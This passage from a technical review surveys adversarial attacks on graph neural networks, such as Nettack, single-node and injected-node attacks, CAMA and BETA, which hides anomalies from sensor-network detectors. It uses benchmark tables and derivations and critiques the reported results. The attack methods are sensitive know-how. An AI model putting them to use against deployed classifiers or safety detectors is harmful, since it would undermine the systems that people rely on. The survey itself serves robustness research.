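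| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.3 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Random | 82.6 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 66.1 |
| Degree | 80.0 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 53.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 83.1 | 54.4 | 65.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| InfMax-Unif | 83.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| GAIM | 67.6 | 61.2 | 57.1 | 61.1 | 47.8 |

GAIM cut the GCN's accuracy from 86.3% to 67.6% on Cora and from 85.0% to 61.1% on Pubmed. It lowered accuracy more than any other attack for every combination of dataset and model except the GAT on Cora, where GC-RWCS and InfMax-Unif both lowered it more. Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 13.0% on Pubmed, but their figures for the three models they attacked give an average loss of 31.6 percentage points.

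The results for the older methods are hard to reconcile with earlier papers. In this rerun, GC-RWCS and InfMax-Unif did less damage than random choice to the GCN on Cora and to both models on Pubmed. For the GAT on Pubmed, the gap was more than 12 points. Ma, Deng and Mei had found the opposite, with GC-RWCS lowering the same kind of model to 55.4% and random choice only to 72.8%. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. A different noise strength or different handling of the feature limits could account for some of it, but GAIM's lead over these methods is weak evidence until someone resolves the conflict.

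Testing GAIM's parts separately is more informative because the rest of the set-up stays fixed. When Yang and colleagues gave every attacked node the same changes, the GCN's accuracy on Cora fell to 77.7%, compared with 67.4% under the full method. More than half of the full method's 19-point loss therefore came from tailoring the changes to each node. Dropping the rule that all targets must flip to the same class also weakened the attack, though by less on average.

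The number of attacked nodes mattered more than the number of altered features. By attacking 5% of the nodes, GAIM lowered the GCN's accuracy to an average of 24.5% over the three citation networks. Altering more features per node strengthened the attack at first, but the effect soon levelled off.

Yang and colleagues also tested GAIM on much larger graphs, where RWCS, GC-RWCS and the InfMax methods scale too poorly to run. On Reddit, a graph of 232,965 posts, altering 0.1% of the nodes with GAIM lowered a GCN's accuracy from 94.1% to 73.1%. The best simple rule, PageRank, lowered it only to 92.4%. Yang and colleagues let each altered feature take the highest or lowest value found anywhere in the data, and they suspect that the wide range of Reddit's features made this attack stronger.

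GAIM is a grey-box attack in the same sense as the 2021 experiments, although Yang and colleagues call it black-box. It needs neither the parameters nor the predictions of the model under attack, but it does need labels to train its surrogate on the same graph.

Yang and colleagues noticed that the best changes for a node's different targets have a lot in common. This is because the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ in their formula multiplies every feature equally, so it affects whether a target flips but not which features are best to change. For a given pair of classes, these features are the same for every target.

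*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar split for attacks on a single target. One factor measures how strongly each attacked node influences the target through the layers, and the other gives the direction in which to change the features. The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs no gradients and takes about 5 milliseconds per target, compared with about 370 for Nettack. It had the highest success rate in all 20 comparisons with Nettack and IG-Attack, though the rates were modest. On Cora, with the largest budget and changes to the target's own features allowed, SepAttack succeeded against 23.0% of targets, Nettack against 19.5% and IG-Attack against 13.0%.

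## Finding the nodes that matter to one prediction

The best node to attack to change one prediction may have little effect on overall accuracy. In the six-node graph, A has the highest random-walk score and F scores well below average. Yet F makes up 0.28 of E's representation after two layers and A only 0.11, so an attacker targeting E should prefer F. Altering F has no effect on A, B or C. On a test set of 1,000 papers, a change that flips one prediction moves accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a ranking based on overall accuracy can easily miss the node responsible.

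### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues that researchers still used for comparison in 2026, takes one target node *v* at a time. It looks for the altered graph $\tilde G$ that most favours some wrong class *c* over the target's original class *y*:

$$\max_{\tilde G}\; \max_{c \neq y}\; \big(\ln Z_{vc} - \ln Z_{vy}\big)$$

Here $Z_{vc}$ is the probability of class *c* for the target, according to a model trained on $\tilde G$. Since this is a poisoning attack, every candidate graph would in principle need its own training run. Nettack avoids this by training a surrogate once on the original graph and keeping its weights fixed during the search. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step, so its class scores are simply

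$$\hat A^2 X W$$

where $\hat A$ holds the GCN's averaging weights, *X* the features and *W* the learned weights of both layers combined. As in GAIM, which later used the same kind of surrogate, the effect of a feature change is the altered node's influence on the target multiplied by how strongly the feature favours the wrong class.

Changing an edge alters $\hat A$ itself. Nettack recalculates the target's scores exactly for each candidate edge, which is fast because only nodes within two steps of the target matter. Zügner and colleagues compared these exact values with gradients, the quantity that GradArgmax relies on. The gradients were often poor estimates and sometimes had the wrong sign. At each step, Nettack makes the single edge or feature change with the highest score, and it stops when the budget runs out.

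Two further rules are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. The first concerns neighbour counts, which in many real networks roughly follow a power law. Nettack accepts an edge change only if one power law fits the counts from the original and altered graphs together almost as well as a separate power law for each. The second rule lets Nettack delete any word from a paper but add only words that tend to occur alongside those already there. Without this rule, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

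The first rule preserves the overall distribution but not the target's own neighbourhood. In the main experiments, the budget was the target's number of neighbours plus two, so a direct attack could give a node more false neighbours than real ones.

### Direct and influencer attacks

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack both as a direct attack on the target and as an influencer attack through five of its neighbours, chosen at random. Each run had 40 targets. Half were chosen at random, and the rest were split between the surrogate's most and least confident correct predictions. The table gives the percentage of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly. Cora-ML is a citation network of 2,810 papers, and Polblogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs.

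| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Random new edges at the target | 61 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 67 | 62 | 86 |

On Cora-ML, the influencer attack lowered the share of correct predictions by 23 percentage points, compared with 89 for the direct attack. It did slightly less damage than linking the target to random nodes of other classes. On Polblogs it had almost no effect, probably because a blog there has about 27 neighbours on average, so five of them contribute little to its prediction.

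The indirect (influencer) attack also required the attacker to see about three quarters of the graph, whereas a direct attack still worked when the attacker saw only the tenth closest to the target. But the five neighbours were chosen at random, and an attacker who can choose which neighbour to control should do better.

### Altering one existing node

*Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) tests how much the choice of node matters when the attacker may alter the features of only one. In this evasion attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the model, or of a close imitation, to find the feature changes that most increase the target's loss. On Cora and Citeseer, the attacker flips one word at a time until the prediction changes or the number of flips reaches the limit.

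The attacked node was chosen in several ways. One way is to pick the node whose features have the largest gradient. Another needs only the graph and picks the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours of its own. The table gives a two-layer GCN's test accuracy in per cent, with a separate attack on each target. The Twitter graph contains about 95,000 users, and the model has to identify the hateful ones.

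| Attacked node | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random, not a neighbour of the target | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Random, within reach of the target | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Neighbour with fewest neighbours | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

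Choosing the neighbour with the fewest neighbours roughly doubled the damage on Cora, from 9 points to 19. A hub, which has many neighbours, influences many nodes, but the GCN's weights reduce its effect on each one. Similarly, in the six-node graph, B makes up 0.19 of A's representation and D only 0.15, although D has the higher total score.

The rule based on neighbour counts beat the gradient on all three citation networks. Finkelshtein and colleagues suggest that a single gradient step cannot tell several harmful candidates apart. The attacker still needs gradients to decide how to alter the chosen node, so only the choice of node is black-box.

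On Twitter, altering a well-chosen neighbour did far more damage than altering the target. The GCN's weights probably explain this, since users there have about 46 neighbours on average. If a target and its neighbours form a group of 50, the target's own features have a weight of 1/50 in one layer, while those of a neighbour with no other connections have a weight of $1/\sqrt{50 \cdot 2}$, or 1/10. The Twitter results come from only 249 test users and varied by about ten points between runs.

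These attacks change few nodes, but they can change much of a node's content. On Citeseer, the attacker could flip up to 37 words in a paper, while an average paper contains about 33 words from the vocabulary. On Cora, the limit was 14 words against an average of about 19. Finkelshtein and colleagues report that the attack usually needs fewer changes than the limit allows.

They also state that one node can force any target into a class the attacker chooses, but their success rates for this harder task are much lower. With the best choice of node, the attack produced the chosen class for 17.0% of targets on Cora, 30.9% on Citeseer and 17.2% on Pubmed.

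Changing a single edge can lower accuracy more than altering a single node. When the attacker could add or delete any one edge in the graph, accuracy on Cora fell to 29.7%. Dai and colleagues had found that deleting the most harmful edge near each target only lowered accuracy to 70.7%, so most of the difference probably comes from being able to add edges.

### Adding one new node

Finkelshtein and colleagues also added a new node to Pubmed with one edge to the target. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, compared with 46.3% when they altered the target itself. A new node has no other neighbours to dilute its influence. They do not report a limit on the new node's features, which may explain part of the gap.

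Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of attack in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*. Their first method, OPTI, optimises the new node's features and its one edge separately for each target. It made a GCN misclassify 100% of targets on a Reddit graph and 98.6% on a graph of Amazon products. On Citeseer, it succeeded on 95.0% of targets when the new paper could have as many words as the longest paper in the data, and on 87.0% when it could have only an average number.

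OPTI takes more than a second per target. G-NIA, the second method, learns from earlier attacks instead. One small neural network takes the target's representation and the model's weights for the correct class and the closest competing class, and produces features for the new node. A second network uses those features to choose whether to link the node to the target or to one of the target's neighbours. After training, G-NIA takes about 2.5 milliseconds per attack, and it works on targets that were not in its training data.

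| Misclassification rate, GCN | Reddit | Amazon products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.2% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| G-NIA | 99.9% | 98.8% | 85.6% |

Most of the attack's effect came from the new node's features. When Tao and colleagues copied these features from a random existing node and linked the new node preferentially to nodes with many neighbours, the misclassification rate was barely higher than on the unattacked graph.

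The sampling of the data also helps explain the near-perfect rate on Reddit. Tao and colleagues sampled 12,000 posts at random from a graph of more than 200,000 and kept the largest connected piece. This removed most of the neighbours, leaving an average of 3.7 per post, so one new neighbour has more influence than it would in the full graph.

They then designed the attacks on a surrogate GCN and applied them to a GAT they had no access to. G-NIA still made the GAT misclassify 94.6% of targets on Reddit. On Citeseer, where features can only be 0 or 1, the GAT misclassified 36.5% of targets, compared with 21.1% without an attack. The continuous features of the other two graphs give an attacker much more freedom.

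### Which attack is more realistic?

Tao and colleagues argue that altering an existing node is unrealistic because it requires access to the database that stores the graph, while anyone can create an account and follow someone. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*, also prefer adding new nodes because an attacker cannot rewire the connections between other people's accounts.

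The objection is weaker against an attacker who owns the existing node. Finkelshtein and colleagues describe a malicious user who joins a social network, behaves normally for a while and makes connections, then publishes a post designed to change the model's prediction about another user. This needs no special access. But the attacker is limited to accounts already near the target, and the losses were modest when the account was chosen at random.

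An attacker who adds a new node must also be able to connect it to the graph. Anyone can follow a public account or cite a paper without consent, but a friend request needs approval, and a sensor network may not allow new devices at all. It is also unclear how easily injected nodes can be detected. Tao and colleagues plotted four injected nodes among the original ones and found that the new nodes blended in, but left tests against detection methods and more robust models to future work.

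### Class activation mapping for whole graphs

A classifier that labels a whole graph has no target node, so an attacker can't choose nodes by how close they are to one. Choosing hubs doesn't help much either. Zhou and colleagues attacked such classifiers by adding nodes to the graphs. With the smaller of their two budgets, initially linking the new nodes to the node with the most neighbours raised the success rate from 41.0% to 47.4% on one set of molecules and made no difference on a set of film-actor networks.

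Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, instead read each node's importance from the model. Their attack, CAMA, uses class activation mapping, a technique that originally located the parts of an image behind a classification. It works for models that pool the final node representations and pass the result through one linear layer. If the pooling step adds them up, the score of class *c* is

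$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{v} \sum_{k} W_{ck}\, h_{vk}$$

where $h_{vk}$ is entry *k* of node *v*'s final representation, $W_{ck}$ is the weight of that entry for class *c*, and $b_c$ is a constant. Each node contributes its own share to the score, and the map keeps the positive shares:

$$L_{vc} = \text{relu}\Big(\sum_k W_{ck}\, h_{vk}\Big)$$

For instance, if three atoms contribute 2, −1 and 0.5 to the score for "causes mutations", their importance scores for that class are 2, 0 and 0.5.

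CAMA ranks the nodes once for each class, then merges these rankings into an additional one. To alter features, it takes the top 10% of nodes from one ranking and adds the same noise to each. It calculates this noise from the model's gradients in nearly the same way as the random-walk attacks of Ma, Ding and Mei. If the prediction doesn't change, CAMA tries the next ranking.

The losses below are in percentage points for a five-layer GCN, which classified between 78% and 89% of the unaltered graphs correctly. PROTEINS contains protein graphs, and the other datasets contain molecules.

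| Choice of nodes | MUTAG | PROTEINS | NCI1 | COX2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.4 | 1.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| Degree | 4.8 | 1.6 | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| PageRank | 4.3 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 25.5 |
| Random-walk column sum | 5.4 | 1.7 | 17.5 | 23.8 |
| CAMA | 10.6 | 2.2 | 33.6 | 52.7 |

On COX2, CAMA lowered the model's performance by 52.7 points by altering about four atoms per molecule, twice the drop achieved with the best centrality measure. On PROTEINS, the drop was only 2.2 points. The nodes CAMA chose were not hubs. On MUTAG, they had 2.1 neighbours on average, compared with 2.2 for random nodes and 3.0 for nodes chosen by random walks.

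Some of CAMA's lead may come from repeated attempts, since with two classes it can try three rankings per graph, while degree and PageRank each supply one. The noise is also chemically meaningless on datasets such as NCI1, where the features record the type of atom, because no possible molecule matches the features after 0.1 is added to an atom's "carbon" entry.

CAMA can also flip edges between highly ranked nodes, up to 10% of the graph's edge count. On COX2, the GCN lost 22.5 points under this attack. It lost 55.2 under PR-BCD, which searches for harmful edges by gradient without ranking nodes first, and 57.9 when Wang and colleagues restricted a learned search for edges to the top-ranked half of the nodes. The ranking was a good filter for that search, but most of the damage came from choosing the edges well. Changing a molecule's bonds can change its true class, and these experiments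 did not test for that.

### An explainer against sensor networks

In a sensor network, the attacker may be unable to reach the target or change any edge. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) presents BETA, an attack for this case. The model under attack predicts each sensor's next reading from earlier readings of that sensor and related ones, and reports an anomaly if the prediction is too far off. The attacker tries to hide a real anomaly at the target sensor, or cause a false alarm there, by slightly changing the readings of a few others. The budget was five sensors in the main experiments and ranged from one to six in further tests.

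BETA is a grey-box attack. The attacker knows the graph, can intercept all the readings and can query the detector, and uses its answers to train a surrogate. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. An explanation method called GAFExplainer learns which edges the surrogate needs to reproduce its prediction for the target.
2. The attacker keeps the most important edges and takes the sensors at their ends as candidates, excluding the target.
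3. If there are too many candidates, the attacker keeps those with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours also score highly.
4. The attacker alters their readings in small steps along the surrogate's gradient, by no more than a tenth of each sensor's range.

Xaviar and Ardakanian attacked two detectors, GDN and TopoGDN, on data from a water treatment plant, a water distribution system and a network of air-quality sensors. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector finds. The next table gives the average drop in F1 over the three datasets, in percentage points.

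| Choice of five sensors | Change to readings | GDN | TopoGDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random values from the full range | 38.0 | 7.9 |
| Nettack's scores | Small gradient steps | 44.7 | 19.9 |
| Explainer and centrality | Small gradient steps | 50.5 | 36.1 |

Giving random readings to randomly chosen sensors caused three quarters as much damage to GDN as BETA did, though the changes were much larger and more conspicuous. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because they differ only in how the attacker chose the sensors. Choosing them with the explainer added about 6 points of damage against GDN and 16 against TopoGDN.

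On the air-quality data, the attack was clearly stronger when the explainer first narrowed the candidates than when the attacker used eigenvector centrality alone. With six altered sensors, GDN classified the target correctly 20% of the time with the explainer and 37% without it. The evidence for eigenvector centrality over other centralities is weaker. With six sensors, it beat the closest alternative by less than half a percentage point, while another run of the same attack gave 25% instead of 20%.

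### From a high rank to a flipped prediction

An explanation usually identifies the nodes that support the current prediction. An attacker needs a node where a permitted change can overturn that prediction, and this may be a different node even when the model is simple enough to explain exactly.

In the six-node graph, two rounds of plain averaging with the original features give D a value of 0.83, so it is blue. Each node contributes its feature multiplied by its walk probability. A contributes the most, 1.17, and E only 0.22, so an explanation based on contributions ranks A far above E. D turns red if A's feature falls by more than 4.29 or E's by more than 3.75. An attacker who can change one feature by at most 4 can therefore flip D through E but not through A. A's contribution is large because its feature is large, but the effect of a change of a given size depends only on the node's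 walk probability.

GAFExplainer has a similar gap because it searches for a part of the graph that can reproduce the prediction, not for the smallest change that would alter it. With class activation mapping, a node's final representation already contains its neighbours' features, so a high score may come from a neighbour. Altering the highly ranked node's own features may then leave much of that score in place. When the attacker explains a surrogate model, the real model may rely on different nodes.

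On PROTEINS, the GCN kept about 97% of its accuracy after CAMA altered the most highly ranked nodes, so altering top-ranked nodes does not guarantee that a prediction flips. The direction of the change also matters. On Pubmed, Finkelshtein and colleagues lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 74.3% by using the gradient to alter the features of a random node within reach of each target, but only to 77.8% by setting one node's features to zero. The CAMA and BETA results support using explanations to shorten the list of candidate nodes, but an attacker still has to change the node and rerun the model to know whether the prediction flips, much as researchers do when they mask nodes to test an explanation.

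## Removing or masking influential nodes

An attacker can also remove a node, and the damage depends on whether this happens before or after training. Removing a node from the input of a trained model changes its neighbours' averages but not the learned weights. Removing it before training changes the weights as well, because the model loses the node's label, if it had one, and learns from altered representations of the nodes around it. Masking removes only the node's features and, as the six-node graph showed, can lead to a different prediction from removing the node.

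| Change | Features | Edges | Training label | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a node after training | Gone | Gone | Already used | Same |
| Removing a node before training | Gone | Gone | Gone | Different |
| Removing only a label before training | Kept | Kept | Gone | Different |
| Masking a node after training | Blank | Kept | Already used | Same |

### Estimating the effect of a missing training node

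The direct way to find which node's removal before training would most damage the model is to delete each node in turn and retrain every time. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* replaces the retraining with an influence function, a formula from statistics that estimates how a model's weights would change if one training example were missing.

The derivation uses a GCN without nonlinear steps, the same kind of model that Nettack trains as its surrogate. The representation $z_j$ of node *j* is row *j* of $\hat A^k X$, where *k* is the number of layers. It contains no learned weights, so training only has to fit a simple classifier to these fixed representations:

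$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \ell(z_j, y_j; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *T* is the set of labelled training nodes, ℓ is the loss on one node, and λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. This objective is convex and has a single minimum, where its gradient is zero.

Removing node *r* disturbs that balance in two ways. If *r* has a label, its term disappears from the sum. The removal also changes the representations of nodes within *k* steps of *r*, from $z_j$ to $z_j + \delta_j$. At the old weights, the gradient of the new objective is therefore

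$$g = \frac{1}{|T|}\Big( -\mathbb{1}[r \in T]\,\nabla\ell(z_r, y_r) + \sum_{j \in T,\, j \neq r} \big[\nabla\ell(z_j + \delta_j, y_j) - \nabla\ell(z_j, y_j)\big]\Big)$$

To find the new minimum, the weights have to move until this gradient is zero again. The Hessian *H*, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives, measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A single step based on it gives

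$$\hat\theta_{-r} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; -H^{-1} g$$

The lost label thus contributes $+\frac{1}{|T|}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_r, y_r)$. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* prints this term with a minus sign, but the derivation gives a plus, as does the restatement in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2025).

To estimate how removing a node would affect the model's predictions, an attacker can multiply the estimated weight change by the gradient of the loss on a set of validation nodes. This gives the expected rise in that loss. The nodes with the largest expected rise are the best ones to remove.

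The six-node graph shows both effects. Suppose B is labelled "red" (−1), D and F are labelled "blue" (+1), and the other nodes are unlabelled. After one round of plain averaging, B, D and F have the values −1.5, 3 and 2. The model multiplies each value by a single weight *w*, and fitting *w* by least squares without regularisation gives *w* = 0.43.

| Removed node | What changes in training | New *w*, retrained | New *w*, estimated |
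|---|---|---|---|
| F | F's label disappears | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| E | D rises from 3 to 4, F from 2 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| A | B falls from −1.5 to −9, D from 3 to 1.5 | 0.14 | −1.19 |

Removing A changes the weight about eleven times as much as removing F, even though A has no label and F is one of only three labelled nodes. The estimate for A is far too large and has the wrong sign because it relies on the Hessian of the original graph, which is a poor approximation once B's value has grown sixfold. The estimates still rank the three nodes correctly, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to pick the most damaging node.

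### Agreement with retraining

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* compares the estimated changes in validation loss with the actual changes after retraining the linear model. The tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed cover removing single edges, whole training nodes, and only a node's training term. The Spearman correlations range from 0.847 to 0.981. Spearman's correlation compares only the order of two lists, so it would be a perfect 1 in the six-node example despite the bad estimate for A.

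The method also took only 25 seconds to estimate the influence of every edge on Cora, while retraining the model once per edge took 371 seconds. Linear models are already quick to retrain, so the time saved might matter more for larger models, but the theory is harder to apply to them.

The derivation requires a convex objective. A GCN with nonlinear steps can have many local minima, and retraining may lead to a different one. Kumar and Hemachandra tested the estimates on GCNs whose training had not necessarily reached a minimum. For single nodes, the correlation between the estimated and actual change in loss was between 0.70 and 0.86. This is lower than for the linear model, but the estimates are still useful for ranking nodes.

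Weak regularisation also makes the estimates worse. The bound on the error grows as λ shrinks, because weakly constrained weights can move further than a single step predicts. On Citeseer, the correlation for edges fell when the researchers weakened the regularisation.

The method adds up the effects of individual nodes, which is a further problem for an attacker who removes many of them. To test this, the researchers deleted random groups of 2 to 350 edges from Cora. The larger the group, the more the sum underestimated its influence. Two nodes can hold similar information, in which case removing one does little harm but removing both does a lot. Kumar and Hemachandra nevertheless found a correlation of about 0.76 for large groups of nodes.

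### Removing labelled papers before training

*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* attacks a GCN by removing the most influential labelled nodes before training. It estimates each node's influence with a linear surrogate model. This is a grey-box poisoning attack because the attacker needs the training and validation labels but not the GCN's parameters.

The percentages in the table refer to the labelled training nodes. On Cora, 15% is 21 papers out of 140. It is 18 papers on Citeseer and 9 on Pubmed. The table gives the GCN's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 runs.

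| Dataset and choice of nodes | None removed | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Cora, degree | 81.1 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 79.0 |
| Cora, influence | 81.1 | 74.7 | 59.8 | 57.9 |
| Citeseer, random | 70.07 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 69.2 |
| Citeseer, degree | 70.07 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| Citeseer, influence | 70.07 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
| Pubmed, random | 79.8 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
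| Pubmed, degree | 79.8 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Pubmed, influence | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

Removing 21 papers chosen by the influence ranking lowered accuracy on Cora by 23.2 percentage points, while removing the 21 labelled papers with the most edges lowered it by 2.1. On Citeseer, the losses were 14.0 and 1.7 points. On Pubmed, removing papers by influence lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4.6 points, about two more than either simple rule did.

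The damage grows unevenly. On Cora, the first seven papers accounted for a loss of 6.4 points, the next seven for 14.9 and the last seven for only 1.9. On Citeseer and Pubmed, removing the top 5% did about as much harm as removing the same number of papers chosen by degree. These groups are very small, with just three papers on Pubmed.

### Lost labels or lost connections

The influence formula covers removing a node together with its edges, but the attack is described only as removing nodes "from the training set", so they may have stayed in the graph. If they did, the GCN lost only their labels and could still use their features and edges. The results would then measure how much a few labels matter, not how much the other nodes depend on messages from the removed ones.

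Even if the papers were in fact removed from the graph, lost connections are unlikely to explain most of the damage on Cora. Removing the best-connected labelled papers would delete more edges than any other choice of the same size, yet it lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average, so removing 21 typical papers would delete about 84 edges. In a separate experiment on the same datasets, the researchers deleted the most influential edges and kept all the labels. Deleting 5% of Cora's edges, or about 271, lowered the GCN's accuracy to 72.8%, still well above 57.9%.

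On Pubmed the order is reversed, with edge deletion doing more damage than the removal of nine labelled papers. Deleting 1% of the edges, or about 443, lowered accuracy to 69.3%. The GCN so depends heavily on some of Pubmed's connections, but removing nine papers can't remove many of them.

The number of lost labels does not explain the drop on Cora either, since removing 21 randomly chosen papers caused a drop of less than a point, so it must matter which labels are lost. Each class has 20 labelled papers, so removing 21 can eliminate all the training examples of one class, and a model trained without any examples of a class does not learn to predict it. Removing nine papers from Pubmed cannot eliminate a whole class, which may be why the loss there was smaller. This is only a conjecture, because *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* does not report which classes the removed papers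 belonged to.

If the conjecture is right, much of the damage comes from the shortage of labels in these benchmarks, and a classifier that ignores edges could show similar damage. Shchur and colleagues had already found that a GCN's accuracy depends heavily on which papers have labels, even without an attacker. Deleting the same papers' labels while leaving the papers in the graph would show how much their connections contribute to the damage.

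Removal can also help a model. When the researchers deleted edges estimated to be harmful, the linear model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.0% on Cora and from 71.9% to 73.7% on Citeseer. Kumar and Hemachandra use the same kind of estimate to find training nodes with wrong labels. If training without a node would lower the loss on a small set of reliable nodes, they treat that node's label as suspect and replace it.

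### Removal from a trained model

NORA, the approximation by Li and colleagues, estimates the effect of removing a node without retraining the model. Ideally, the model would train on data from a world in which the node had never existed, but nobody has those data, and the other nodes' labels might be different there. Li and colleagues therefore keep the trained weights and assume that the patterns of influence the model has learned are fairly stable.

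In a trained GNN, removing a node takes its representation out of its neighbours' averages and gives the remaining nodes more weight in those averages. Later layers then spread both changes to more distant nodes.

NORA approximates the three effects with gradients and a correction for the changed weights. In simplified form, the formula that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization*, restate is

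$$F(r) \;\approx\; \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} c_{r,l}\, \Big\lVert \frac{\partial f_r}{\partial h_r^{(l)}} \circ h_r^{(l)} \Big\rVert_1 \;+\; k\, T_r$$

Here $f_r$ is the sum of the class probabilities that the model predicts for all nodes except *r*, and ∘ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The factors $c_{r,l}$ depend on the node's degree, and *k* is a constant that the user has to tune.

The gradient multiplied by the representation is a linear estimate of what happens if the representation shrinks to zero. At the input layer, where the representation is the node's features, this estimates the effect of masking the node. The term $T_r$ covers part of the effect of removal that masking leaves out. Removing *r* leaves each of its neighbours with one fewer node to average, so the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ in a weight becomes $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. NORA adds up these increases around *r*.

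NORA scores all nodes with one forward pass through the network and one backward pass for the gradients. To do this, it adds up the changes at the other nodes before taking absolute values, whereas the true influence adds up the absolute changes. The two agree if removing a node pushes every other node towards the same classes. In the six-node graph, removing A changes B and C by −7 each, D by +0.92 and E by −0.5. The absolute changes add up to 15.42, and the absolute value of the plain sum is 13.58, so the shortcut causes only a small error. The error would be much larger for a node whose removal makes one community bluer and another redder.

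Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no attack that removes nodes, because removal is uncommon in attack scenarios. The poisoning attack on the citation networks had already appeared, but it removes nodes before training, whereas NORA measures the effect of removing them after training.

### Hiding nodes to test an explanation

Researchers who develop explanation methods often hide nodes for a different purpose. If an explanation has found the nodes that a model relies on, hiding them should hurt the prediction more than hiding other nodes. A common measure, often called fidelity, is the average loss of confidence over *M* examples:

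$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} \big(p_g - p_g^{\text{masked}}\big)$$

where $p_g$ is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction for example *g*, and $p_g^{\text{masked}}$ is the probability it gives to the same class after the masking. If hiding the three highest-ranked atoms of a molecule lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the molecule contributes 0.4. Other versions of the test measure the loss of accuracy instead.

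Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Homology*, ran an accuracy test on the component-counting task of Dai and colleagues. They ranked nodes by how much each one affects the number of connected components, β:

$$s(i) = \sum_{C \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\; \big|\beta(C \cup \{i\}) - \beta(C)\big|$$

The sum runs over every group *C* of the other nodes. The fraction weights the groups as if the nodes arrived one by one in a random order, so the score is the average change in the number of components when node *i* arrives. The score is a variant of the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's earnings among its members.

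In the six-node graph, A scores 1, D and E score 2/3, and B, C and F score 1/2. The graph has no loops, so the score depends only on a node's number of neighbours. In graphs with loops, a well-connected node can matter less because other paths still connect its neighbours. The number of groups doubles with every extra node, so exact calculation is feasible only for small graphs.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their test 20 times, each time with 6,000 new random graphs, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They trained a structure2vec network, then masked nodes in the test graphs, choosing either those with the highest scores, those with the lowest scores or random ones. Masking the top nodes lowered accuracy the most, to between 40% and 50%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Masking the bottom nodes lowered it the least.

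Masking may have changed the true answers, which would weaken what the researchers call surprising evidence of poor robustness. If masking hides a node's edges as well, hiding A splits the six-node graph into three components, and "three" becomes the right answer. The score gives higher values to exactly those nodes whose removal changes the number of components. In one of their examples, the network counted one component in the original graph and two after they masked the most influential node, which could be correct. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the labels. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only edits that preserved the number of components.

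A more general objection to masking tests is that the masked graphs may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, a masked Cora paper contains no words. If the model's confidence falls, the model may have depended on the hidden words, or it may simply handle empty papers badly. MBExplainer reduces this problem by rescaling the features so that zero is the average value, but an average paper can still be unlike any real one.

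Zhang and colleagues compared top-ranked nodes with random ones, which reduces the problem because both groups are equally blank. But blanking a hub puts unusual values into many more averages than blanking a node with one neighbour, so a ranking that merely favours hubs can still look like a good explanation.

Retraining the model on masked graphs would bring such graphs into its training distribution. However, the test would then measure whether a new model can perform well without the hidden features, perhaps by using similar information elsewhere, and would no longer show which features the original model used.

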